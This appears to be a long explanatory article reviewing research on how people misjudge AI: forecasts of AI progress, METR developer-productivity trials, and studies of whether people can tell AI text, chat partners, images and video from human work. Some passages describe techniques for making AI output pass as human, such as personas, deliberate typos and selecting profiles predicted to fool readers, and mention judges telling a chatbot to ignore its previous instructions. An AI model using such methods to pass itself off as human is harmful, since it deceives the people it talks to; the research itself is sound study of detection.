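The first is again the Millennium Prize problems. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one and might do so within 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. The Riemann proof came 17 months after the president's remark and about four months after Hassabis's 18 months were up.

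LEAP quotes neither of them naming a system they had tried. Hassabis was describing unpublished work at his own company, which outsiders could not check. Mayland said his forecast depended most on whether to take Hassabis seriously. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed what companies say. Discounting a claim from someone with a product to promote is usually sensible, but outsiders who do so will have outdated beliefs whenever the claim is true.

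In the other case, the specialists' own field was prediction. *How well can large language models predict the future*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, quotes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver estimated that AI would take 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen estimated one or two.

The record up to then supported Silver's view. The forecasting site Metaculus gives professionals and AI "bots" some of the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots, according to its *FutureEval spring results*. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the professionals' lead as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then 8.9, 17.7 and, in the second quarter of 2025, 20.0. The margins of error are wide, but the figures did not suggest that the bots were catching up.

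Then the professionals' lead nearly disappeared. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. If Metaculus's professionals count as top forecasters, Cowen was right. Silver knew how the bots were doing at the time, but he mistakenly expected the next year to resemble the last one.

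The optimist came closer in both cases, but two cases cannot show how often that happens.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known experiment on expert beliefs about AI found that experts overestimated it rather than underestimated it. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

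The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of early 2025. The researchers measured its effect as:

change in time = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that would have taken 100 minutes without it took about 119. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and afterward they still thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were even further off, though they knew the study's design and had an incentive to be accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction (61 minutes) and machine-learning experts 38% (62 minutes).

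Capability lag cannot explain this error, because everyone overestimated the tools. The developers had also just spent weeks using a current system, so their opinion was not based on an old one. Like the chatbot users who misjudged how long small tasks would take, they were wrong about how much AI helped them.

The study was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues warned that the study did not cover other kinds of programming or future models. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them particular to the setting. AI has less to add where developers know a huge code base intimately and have strict standards.

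METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with it, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR doesn't trust those figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the work where AI probably helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much, and is changing the experiment's design.

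An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing people and tasks. The estimated speedup rose from about 6% to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

The original 19% slowdown may thus have become a source of capability lag itself. *AI made developers slower, then December happened* (2026) points out that METR measured one set of tools at one moment. Andrej Karpathy called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated in October 2025, but by January 2026 he was describing a phase shift. Someone who read about the trial in 2025 and read nothing newer would have a well-founded belief about tools that few developers still use.

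Developers' own estimates may still be unreliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR considers value the better measure, because people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

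Seven people put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could find public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may instead have given its result too much weight.

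## Why do readers take AI text for human writing?

Researchers have studied misattribution most closely in text, because readers can explain their judgments and researchers can check those explanations against what the model wrote.

### What readers thought a machine could not write

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid 780 people on a crowdwork site to read five short passages and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. Half the readers saw a mix of human texts and texts from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other half saw a mix of human texts and texts from its successor, GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, compared with 50% for random guessing.

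Readers tested on GPT-3 were no less sure of their answers than those tested on GPT-2. In both groups, about half the answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine. Readers in the GPT-3 group judged nearly two-thirds of the texts to be human, whether GPT-3 or a person had written them. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about zero, down from about 0.4 with GPT-2.

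Clark and colleagues then sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 group. Almost half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style. One reader decided that a person had written a text because it lacked an Oxford comma, and another because the punctuation was perfect. A quarter of the reasons concerned content, and the other 28% were about what machines can or cannot do. For example, one reader chose "human" because the text "talked about love which robots know nothing about". Another noticed that a recipe said to marinate apples for "about" 30 minutes, and thought a machine would have left out the "about". A third chose "human" because an article quoted somebody, reasoning that AI cannot interview people.

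None of these features ruled out GPT-3, but readers were wrong about them for different reasons. One reader thought AI usually had terrible grammar, which had been a fair description of many earlier systems. The remark about love was never true of any language model's writing. It depends on the assumption that a machine must feel something to write about it, and the remark about interviews depends on the assumption that a quotation must come from a conversation. A reader could make either mistake without having used an old system.

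Clark and colleagues suspected that low expectations of machine writing were one cause of the poor accuracy. They tried to raise those expectations by giving 1,170 new readers one of three short lessons before asking them to judge GPT-3's texts. Some read advice to look for repetition and contradictions and to be careful about judging by grammar and style. Others practised on three passages and saw the answer with an explanation each time. The rest compared three pairs of passages, each with a human and a machine-written text that started from the same prompt. Accuracy was 52% after the advice, 55% after the practice and 53% after the comparisons. Only the practice made a statistically significant difference.

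The practice changed how readers judged the texts. Among the reasons they gave, the share about machines' abilities fell from 28% to 17.5%, while the share about content doubled. They also called more of the texts machine-written. Accuracy rose from 48% to 57% on stories, perhaps because the examples showed readers that a machine could be creative, but only from 51% to 53% on news articles. The gain was not significant for any one kind of text. Confidence grew much more than accuracy, with "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%. Readers saw only three examples, but the result suggests that a reader can give up a false belief about machines and still find little in a short passage that shows whether a machine wrote it.

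### Which cues worked and which misled

Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to tell AI-generated personal profiles from human-written ones, and in the main experiments they were right only 50% to 52% of the time. GPT-2 generated the AI profiles of home-rental hosts, and GPT-3 generated the dating and professional ones. Paying readers for correct answers did not help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

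The readers were wrong half the time, yet they agreed with one another about which profiles looked AI-made slightly more than they would have by guessing. They must have been using the same cues, and some of those cues must have been bad.

Jakesch and colleagues looked for these cues by measuring features of every profile rather than relying on readers' explanations, since people often don't know why they reached a decision. A computer counted features such as pronouns, long words and words about family, and 1,300 other people flagged profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then fitted two statistical models to these features, one to predict whether readers would call a profile AI-generated and the other to predict whether AI had generated it. They considered a cue valid if it pointed to the same answer in both models, and misleading if it swayed readers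 but was unrelated to the true source or pointed to the opposite one.

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers said "AI" | Change in the odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
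| Contractions, such as "don't" | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear change |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear change |

The first three cues were valid, though readers gave far too little weight to repetition. The next four misled them, and the last two were useless. A simple rule labeled a profile AI-generated if at least a third of the people checking it had flagged it as nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers. So the profiles contained a weak signal that people could notice, but the bad cues cancelled it out.

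Jakesch and colleagues think people picked up these habits from the media and from other social situations, which is more likely than that they learned them from older chatbots. The journal received their paper in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so few participants can have had much experience of AI that wrote fluently about itself. The idea that a machine would sound stiff and never mention its family may come from fiction as much as from any real system.

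The researchers also showed how a sender could exploit these misleading cues. They trained software on the readers' verdicts to predict which profiles people would take for human, and it did so somewhat better than chance. They then used it to select newly generated profiles that seemed likely to pass as human. New readers called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles by real people. For selected professional profiles, the figure was 71%.

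The software correctly predicted whether an individual reader would take a profile for human writing only about 58% of the time. That was accurate enough to help someone who can generate any number of profiles and keep only those most likely to pass as human. Producing such profiles did not require a better language model either, since, as Jakesch and colleagues note, mentioning family more often takes no extra intelligence.

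### What players of "Human or Not?" had learned from ChatGPT

People can test their beliefs about AI in conversation because a chat partner, unlike a profile, can answer questions. In spring 2023, more than 1.5 million people did this in "Human or Not?", an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bots ran on GPT-4, AI21's own Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere.

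In *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), players correctly identified 60% of the bots and 73% of the people. This gives a d′ of about 0.9, far better than the readers of short passages managed. Players leaned slightly towards answering "human".

AI21 Labs reported that many of the players' strategies came from limits they had encountered in ChatGPT and similar products. So their beliefs were based on real, recent experience and were often right about ChatGPT, but the developers had set up the game's bots to behave differently.

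Players assumed, for instance, that bots don't make typos or use slang. ChatGPT seldom did either unless asked, but the game's developers did ask. One of their prompts describes Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, who is sassy, makes spelling mistakes and never uses capital letters. In 26,000 conversations where Jannai and colleagues found a comment about spelling, players identified only 54.7% of the bots. The researchers suspect that these players noticed a mistake and took it as proof that they were talking to a person.

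Players also asked their partners where they were from or what they were doing, because they expected a bot to have no personal history. Language models can easily make one up, having learned from huge numbers of personal stories, and the prompts gave each character details such as a name, age, job and home town. Personal questions neither helped nor misled players, who identified about 60% of the bots in 650,000 conversations about personal relationships and 400,000 about opinions and preferences, the same share as in the game as a whole.

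The belief that bots can't discuss current events had the best foundation. A language model's training data end at some date, and without an outside source, the model has no information about later events. Players therefore asked about the weather, the news and the latest TikTok dances. The developers had anticipated this and put local news, weather reports and popular tweets into some of the prompts. When players talked about social media trends, they identified 55.4% of the bots, fewer than usual, and 79.7% of the people, more than usual. These figures give a d′ of about 1.0, so players were no worse than usual at telling bots from people, but they were more willing to accept a chat partner as human if the partner could discuss a trend.

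Questions about geopolitical conflicts worked better, and players identified 68% of the bots in 2,500 such conversations. Jannai and colleagues suggest that the bots may not have had all the relevant news. If so, the players' belief was correct wherever the developers had not supplied that news.

Rudeness was a good sign that a player was human until bots imitated it. Players who used rude or vulgar language convinced 86.7% of their human partners that they were human, but people identified only 52.1% of the vulgar bots as bots. Evidently, people had come to expect machines to be polite because ChatGPT was.

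Some knowledge of ChatGPT did help players spot bots. Those who made requests that AI normally refuses identified 64.9% of the bots. Others asked their partner to spell a word backwards, which was hard for 2023 models because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Some switched to another language and caught bots that replied sensibly while claiming to speak only English.

Experience could also lead players to overthink. Many people pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. When a bot talked nonsense, players often decided that it was "too dumb" to be AI and must be a person joking.

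The players knew how a chatbot behaves when its maker wants a polite assistant, and they assumed the underlying model could do no more than that. The age of their information had little to do with these mistakes, since GPT-4 was about a month old when the game began and their picture of ChatGPT was hardly older.

### Turing tests from GPT-4 to GPT-5

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) compared many prompts for the same models and found that the instructions made a large difference to how often judges took a model for human. Judges chatted by text with one partner for five minutes, then decided whether it was human. They called the most successful version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games and the least successful in 6%. They called real people human in 66% of games, the rule-based chatbot ELIZA in 22%, and the best version of GPT-3.5 in 20%.

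Some of the prompts differed mainly in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they told GPT-4 to make. In each of three comparisons, the pass rate was higher when the prompt asked for more mistakes, rising from 20% to 24%, from 35% to 50%, and from 12% to 39%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because some versions played very few games, one of them only 16. GPT-4 could also be too informal, and the best prompt revised an earlier one by telling it to be a little less so.

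Judges often mentioned slang and abbreviations when they mistook GPT-4 for a person, but rarely when they correctly recognised a real person. In 2026, Finnish judges made the same mistake with ChatGPT 5.2.

In a controlled replication, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, still less often than they did real people. A pass rate near 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that judges can't tell the difference. Judges in the 2023 test could tell GPT-4 from real people, though not well. They called GPT-4 "AI" in half of its games and real people "AI" in only a third of theirs, for a d′ (a measure of how well they could tell the two apart) of about 0.4.

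Turing's original three-party test is stricter, because the judge must choose between a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 284 students and online workers, who had five minutes per game. A later round gave another 205 people 15 minutes. Some models received only short instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures show how often judges chose the AI as the human:

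| Model | Short instructions, 5 minutes | Persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

ELIZA managed 23% in the short games and 17% in the long ones, so judges were paying enough attention to catch a weak machine.

When GPT-4.5 had short instructions, judges picked out the real person 64% of the time, but when it had the persona, they chose the AI almost three times out of four. The model was the same both times, so a belief about how well GPT-4.5 chats could have helped judges in both cases only if it took the instructions into account, which judges can't see.

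Jones and Bergen explain that a model can appear human more often than real people do because judges have no direct way to measure humanlikeness. Judges compare each partner with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI, so a model can pass as human by resembling their idea of a person or by differing from their idea of an AI. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old, while the real people had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wonder whether those people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instruction.

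Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. His explanation fits the 2023 comparisons, but the newer experiment cannot confirm it because the persona changed the model's character, tone and vocabulary at once, and any of these could have persuaded the judges.

Some kinds of imperfection were still good evidence that a partner was human. Judges who chose a partner because it didn't know something that any AI should know were among the most accurate. To imitate that ignorance, a model has to identify which knowledge would look suspicious and withhold it, which may be harder than leaving out a comma. The few judges who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions also did well. But judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

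Knowing about AI didn't reliably make judges more accurate. In 2023, people who said they knew something about language models did better than people who said they knew nothing. In the three-party tests, neither such knowledge nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. People who use ChatGPT heavily for writing can detect AI-written articles very well, so the right kind of experience may help with longer texts even though it didn't in chats.

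GPT-5 does not pass every test of this sort either. *Beyond pass or fail* reports above-chance detection, even though its 1,920 participants made only one judgement each and had less to work with than a judge who can ask questions for 15 minutes. More conversation therefore does not always make detection easier, and it may give a well-instructed model more chances to be convincing.

### When good writing looks human

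In the chats, AI passed partly by making mistakes. With poetry, readers took AI's work for human because they liked it.

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by well-known poets and five imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they were more likely to call an AI poem human than a real poet's. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems. They gave lower ratings when told that AI had written a poem, but the AI poems scored higher than the human ones on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

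These readers expected AI poetry to be bad, so a poem they enjoyed looked human to them. Suppose a reader expects to enjoy 50% of human poems but only 20% of AI poems. If the two kinds are equally common, a poem the reader enjoys will seem 71% likely to be human. But if the reader actually enjoys 50% of the human poems and 60% of the AI poems, an enjoyable poem is slightly more likely to be by AI. A reader who calls every enjoyable poem human and every other poem AI will then be right about 50% of the human poems and 40% of the AI poems, or 45% overall.

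Readers who noticed no difference between the poems would score about 50%. Reliably lower scores mean that readers noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The effect was small, at 3.4 percentage points below chance, but it counts against the idea that people notice no difference between AI text and human writing.

Porter and Machery think readers took ChatGPT's poems for human writing because they were easy to follow. Real poets' work is often difficult, and readers who were not experts seem to have mistaken that difficulty for a machine's incoherence. Nonsense had been a valid sign of AI in the profiles that GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote, but the same cue led people to judge serious human poetry to be AI-generated. The cue may be outdated, or it may never have suited poems, since human poets wrote obscurely long before language models existed.

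Readers apparently make similar errors with short stories. In August, the German news agency dpa (2026) reported on research from Cambridge University Press in which readers could not tell whether AI had generated a story. They also liked AI-generated stories if they thought a person had written them.

### Does a bigger model fool more readers?

A recent study of news, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found that newer and larger models did not fool more readers than older and smaller ones. This counts against the explanation that people misjudge AI text because the systems have improved. The study collected 2,318 judgements of short news fragments. The AI fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three models that anyone can download, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. These three have 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.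 Readers rated each fragment from 0 (certainly a machine) to 100 (certainly a human).

The average ratings for all six models fell between 44 and 55, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = .09). Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot detect AI-written news and that even small models write it convincingly.

A non-significant result does not prove that the models were equal, but which model had written a fragment explained only about 0.4% of the variation in readers' ratings. Any difference between models was therefore tiny compared with the disagreement between readers. This supports Loth and colleagues on these fragments. It does not isolate the effect of model size, because the six models came from four companies that trained them differently, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its three.

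The comparison between AI and human writing is much weaker because about 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements were about human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

The collection was also so lopsided that a reader who answered "machine" every time would correctly label 98% of the fragments without being able to tell machine text from human text. This could explain two of the study's other findings. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of .35), and accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments before people tired. In both cases, readers may have been more inclined to suspect a machine rather than better at recognising machine text.

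The numbers also conflict. Loth and colleagues give 1,054 participants who each rated at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the total they report. In the same team's *Interrupting the Chain*, participants were poor, but not hopeless, at judging whether text came from AI.

Other studies did find that the model matters. Clark and colleagues found that readers were eight percentage points less accurate with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. When Jones and Bergen gave their best prompt to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judges called GPT-3.5 human in 14% of games and GPT-4 in 50%, although GPT-3.5 played only 28 games with that prompt.

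The results are compatible if how much a better model can gain depends on the task. A weak model has more chances to make a revealing mistake in a five-minute conversation than in a short passage, so improvements are easier to detect in conversation. In 2021, readers could already only guess whether local news was written by GPT-3 or a person, and a better model can't make them do worse than guessing. All six models in the news study were newer than GPT-3, so they may already have been good enough to leave readers guessing when the study began.

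The newest model in the study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the study cannot show how people judge the best systems of 2026. But it suggests that a small, free model that was already two years old might be enough for someone who wants to pass off short AI-written news items as human work.

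## Why do viewers take AI images and video for real ones?

Early AI images often contained mistakes that anyone could see, such as a hand with six fingers, so viewers had better evidence to go on than readers of AI text did. Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by Epoch AI, that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as AI-generated, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025.

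Das describes the newer figure as close to chance, but whether it is depends on how often people also mistake real photographs for AI images. If they do so 30% of the time, for example, d′ is about 0.6, so they can still tell the newer images from photographs to some extent. At the same rate, d′ for the early Midjourney images would be about 1.1. As long as viewers were equally suspicious of old and new images, the drop means the newer ones are harder to recognise as AI.

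### The flaws that viewers learned to look for

In March 2023, Midjourney images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest spread on social media. They looked realistic at first glance, but *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) identifies distorted hands and faces, people holding objects in implausible ways, and shadows that didn't match the things that cast them.

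Midjourney is a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles the pictures it learned from. Nothing in this process counts fingers or works out where a shadow should fall, so a picture can look right overall and be wrong in its details. Kamali and colleagues sorted these mistakes into five types:

- **Anatomical:** extra or missing fingers, an empty gaze, overlapping teeth, or bodies that merge in group pictures.
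- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, overly soft hair, and the glossy perfection of a professional photo shoot.
- **Functional:** slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or lettering that makes no sense.
- **Physical:** shadows that fall in different directions, or a reflection that faces the wrong way.
- **Sociocultural:** scenes that would be very unlikely in real life, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

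News outlets and online forums taught people to spot AI images by checking fingers, eyes, lettering and gloss, which was sound advice at the time. Unlike the idea that a machine cannot write about love, the belief that AI cannot draw hands came from looking at what image generators produced.

The flaws faded gradually, and users could remove some of them without waiting for a better model. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues set up Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download and modify, to redraw faulty hands and faces in an extra step. They used small add-on models to give people wrinkles and make the pictures look like iPhone snapshots. With Midjourney, they got more realistic results by changing the prompt. One series of prompts began with a plain request for a portrait of Barack Obama and ended with a request for a grainy official portrait shot on Kodak film. Users could ask for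 less glossy pictures this way, just as the people who prompted chatbots asked for slang.

An expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared from AI images by July 2026. Glossy skin seems to have lasted longer, at least in some generators, since skin texture still helped people recognise AI portraits made in July 2025.

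A malformed hand still shows that a picture came from AI, but a normal hand is no longer much evidence that it is real. Suppose that half of all pictures of people come from AI, that 60% of those show a malformed hand, and that no real photograph does. A picture with normal hands then has a 71% chance of being real. If generators improve until only 5% of AI pictures show a malformed hand, that chance falls to 51%. A viewer who still relies on hands will catch one in 20 AI pictures instead of 12, and will be too confident that the other 19 are real.

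In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high school art students tried to tell six human artworks from six AI ones. They recognised about 70% of the human works but exactly half of the AI works. They looked for the old cues of distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering, but neither was reliable for high-quality AI art. Smoothness was a doubtful cue in any case, because human artists can paint smoothly too.

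### What made AI images hard to recognise in 2024

Many people could still recognise AI images in 2024, even ones chosen for their realism. In an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, 50,444 visitors to a public website made 749,828 judgements between February and August of that year. The main part of the experiment used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs, for a d′ of about 1.35.

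Some visitors did much better. Among those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. People who visit a website about detecting fakes are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the general public might do worse. But the researchers left out 68 AI images and four real ones because visitors got them right more than 90% of the time. With those included, visitors would have recognised more than 76% of the AI images.

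Before that exclusion, up to 99% of answers about the easiest AI images were correct, but no real photograph had more than 92% correct answers. Kamali and colleagues explain that AI images sometimes contain a definitive flaw. A real photograph has no equivalent feature that proves it is real, so a viewer who finds no flaw still has some reason to doubt it.

The type of scene made a modest difference. Visitors recognised 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of AI pictures showing one person's whole body, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene, and Kellogg Insight's explanation is that a group picture gives the generator more chances to make a mistake. The averages only partly support this, because candid groups were the most complex scenes but were almost as hard as portraits. The pattern is clearer among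 the tenth of images that people found hardest, which included about 16% of portraits and 3% of AI-generated posed groups.

Viewers also did better when they had longer to look. After a visitor's first five images, the website randomly chose whether to show each image for one, five, ten or 20 seconds, or for as long as the visitor liked. Because the viewing times were random, the improvement can't be due to careful people choosing to look longer. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is closer to the one-second condition.

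The researchers made the images more convincing by selecting which ones to show. They had generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. For comparison, they later generated at least 11 images for each of 39 prompts and showed visitors all 482 without selecting the best. They concluded that realism still depended heavily on a person picking out the good images, which would make it harder to automate the production of convincing fakes in large numbers. That conclusion applies to the generators of 2024. With a better model, a person would have fewer unconvincing images to discard.

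### Faces that look more human than real ones

A close-up of a face avoids many of these problems because it usually has no hands, lettering or crowd. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, could already produce convincing faces before diffusion models became popular. In a GAN, one network is trained to make images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

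*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) recounts two earlier findings about synthetic faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people often failed to tell GAN faces from real ones and rated the GAN faces as more trustworthy. Miller and colleagues (2023) described "AI hyperrealism", in which people judge some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they do real faces.

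Guessing would not produce hyperrealism, so people must have noticed some difference and taken it for a sign of a real person, as with ChatGPT's poems.

Capability lag is not an obvious explanation either, because the faces that made GANs famous date from about 2018 to 2020. In a 2025 Microsoft quiz, GAN faces still fooled about 55% of viewers and were among the most convincing fakes, according to TechSpot's *Think you can tell a fake image from a real one?*. Someone whose idea of AI was five years out of date could still have known that such faces existed. TechSpot attributes their success partly to the lack of details that generators struggle with. If so, even viewers with current beliefs about AI would have had few flaws to notice.

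### Why one study finds 85% accuracy and another 54%

Kim and Kim's own experiment suggests that people can still recognise AI faces. In July 2025, they generated 70 portraits with ChatGPT-4o and 70 with Google's Imagen 3, and added 70 real ones from a collection of Flickr photographs. Over the following months, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits. They were right 85.2% of the time on average, and half of them scored at least 90%.

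AI made two-thirds of these 210 portraits, so if the test drew evenly from all of them, a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. A score of 85% is well above that, and the young adults in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* also scored about 85%.

Participants who said they encountered AI more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.25 among people who took the test on a phone and 0.13 among those who used a computer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of this reflects age, since accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over 40 years. Less exposure to AI explained a small part of this decline on phones and no reliable part of it on computers. These results are weak evidence that experience of AI helps people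 recognise it.

Confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.41 on phones. However, Kim and Kim asked about confidence after the test, so people may have felt confident because they had found the portraits easy. The result doesn't show that confident people are better at detection in general.

Some familiar cues still worked on these portraits. Phone users who said they relied on texture scored four points higher than otherwise similar participants. Those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher, and those who went by intuition scored 1.9 points higher. People also recognised AI portraits faster than real ones, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found a flaw.

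Microsoft's quiz gave a lower figure. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found that 62% of about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people were correct. The AI images came from DALL-E 3, Amazon Titan v1, Midjourney v6 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, according to PC Gamer. The researchers thought that 62% probably overestimated people's ability at the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real Photos* (2025).

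The lowest figure comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025). Pavão took real pictures of men and women from a large online collection, ran each caption through Midjourney v7 several times, and kept the most realistic results. In 233 rounds of 20 images, 165 people were right 53.8% of the time. They recognised 51.8% of the AI images and 55.8% of the real ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, where 0 means people can't tell the two apart at all.

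| Study | Generators | Which AI images people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney V5 and V6, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | The most realistic of more than 3,000, all of people | 76% of AI images, 74% of real ones |
| Roca and colleagues | Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion, Titan | Many subjects, including landscapes | 62% overall |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | The most realistic of several attempts at each prompt, all of people | 52% of AI images, 56% of real ones |
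| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Portraits modelled on real ones | 85% overall |

The age of the generators can't explain these differences. People did best on portraits made in July 2025, which were newer than everything in Microsoft's quiz, and worst on images from Midjourney v7, which dates from the same year.

Curation probably explains much of the gap between Pavão's result and Kim and Kim's. Pavão looked for the hardest cases, and says that many of the pictures he generated still looked artificial. He defends this choice by arguing that people who share AI portraits online also pick the best ones. His figure is therefore the better guide when somebody is trying to deceive, while Kim and Kim's may be closer for less carefully selected portraits. But curation isn't the whole explanation, since Kamali and colleagues also chose their most realistic images and people still recognised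 76% of them.

The difficulty also depends on the generator. Kim and Kim's participants found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to judge than Imagen 3's, although the two sets were equally new. They also saw portraits from only two generators and, unlike Pavão's participants, got feedback on four practice portraits, which could have shown them what to look for.

Microsoft's quiz covered a wider range of subjects, and Roca and colleagues found that people were better at judging human portraits than landscapes. But TechSpot reports an accuracy of only 65% for images of people, so the landscapes don't explain most of the gap. Some of the hardest images were real photographs with one part replaced by AI. A viewer could correctly see that almost all of the picture was real and still give the wrong answer.

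Differences between the participants are a less likely reason for Pavão's low figure. Many came from his personal and professional contacts, and he thinks they knew more about AI than most people, which should have raised their scores.

His participants took about seven seconds per image. Their quick answers were close to random, and their slower answers were more often correct. They chose their own pace, so those who took longer may simply have been more skilled, but the result agrees with what Kamali and colleagues found when they assigned viewing times at random.

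### Video

Research on the newest video generators also finds that people miss about half of the fakes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real and 2,420 generated clips, each showing one person talking to a webcam, making an official statement or giving a studio interview. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones.

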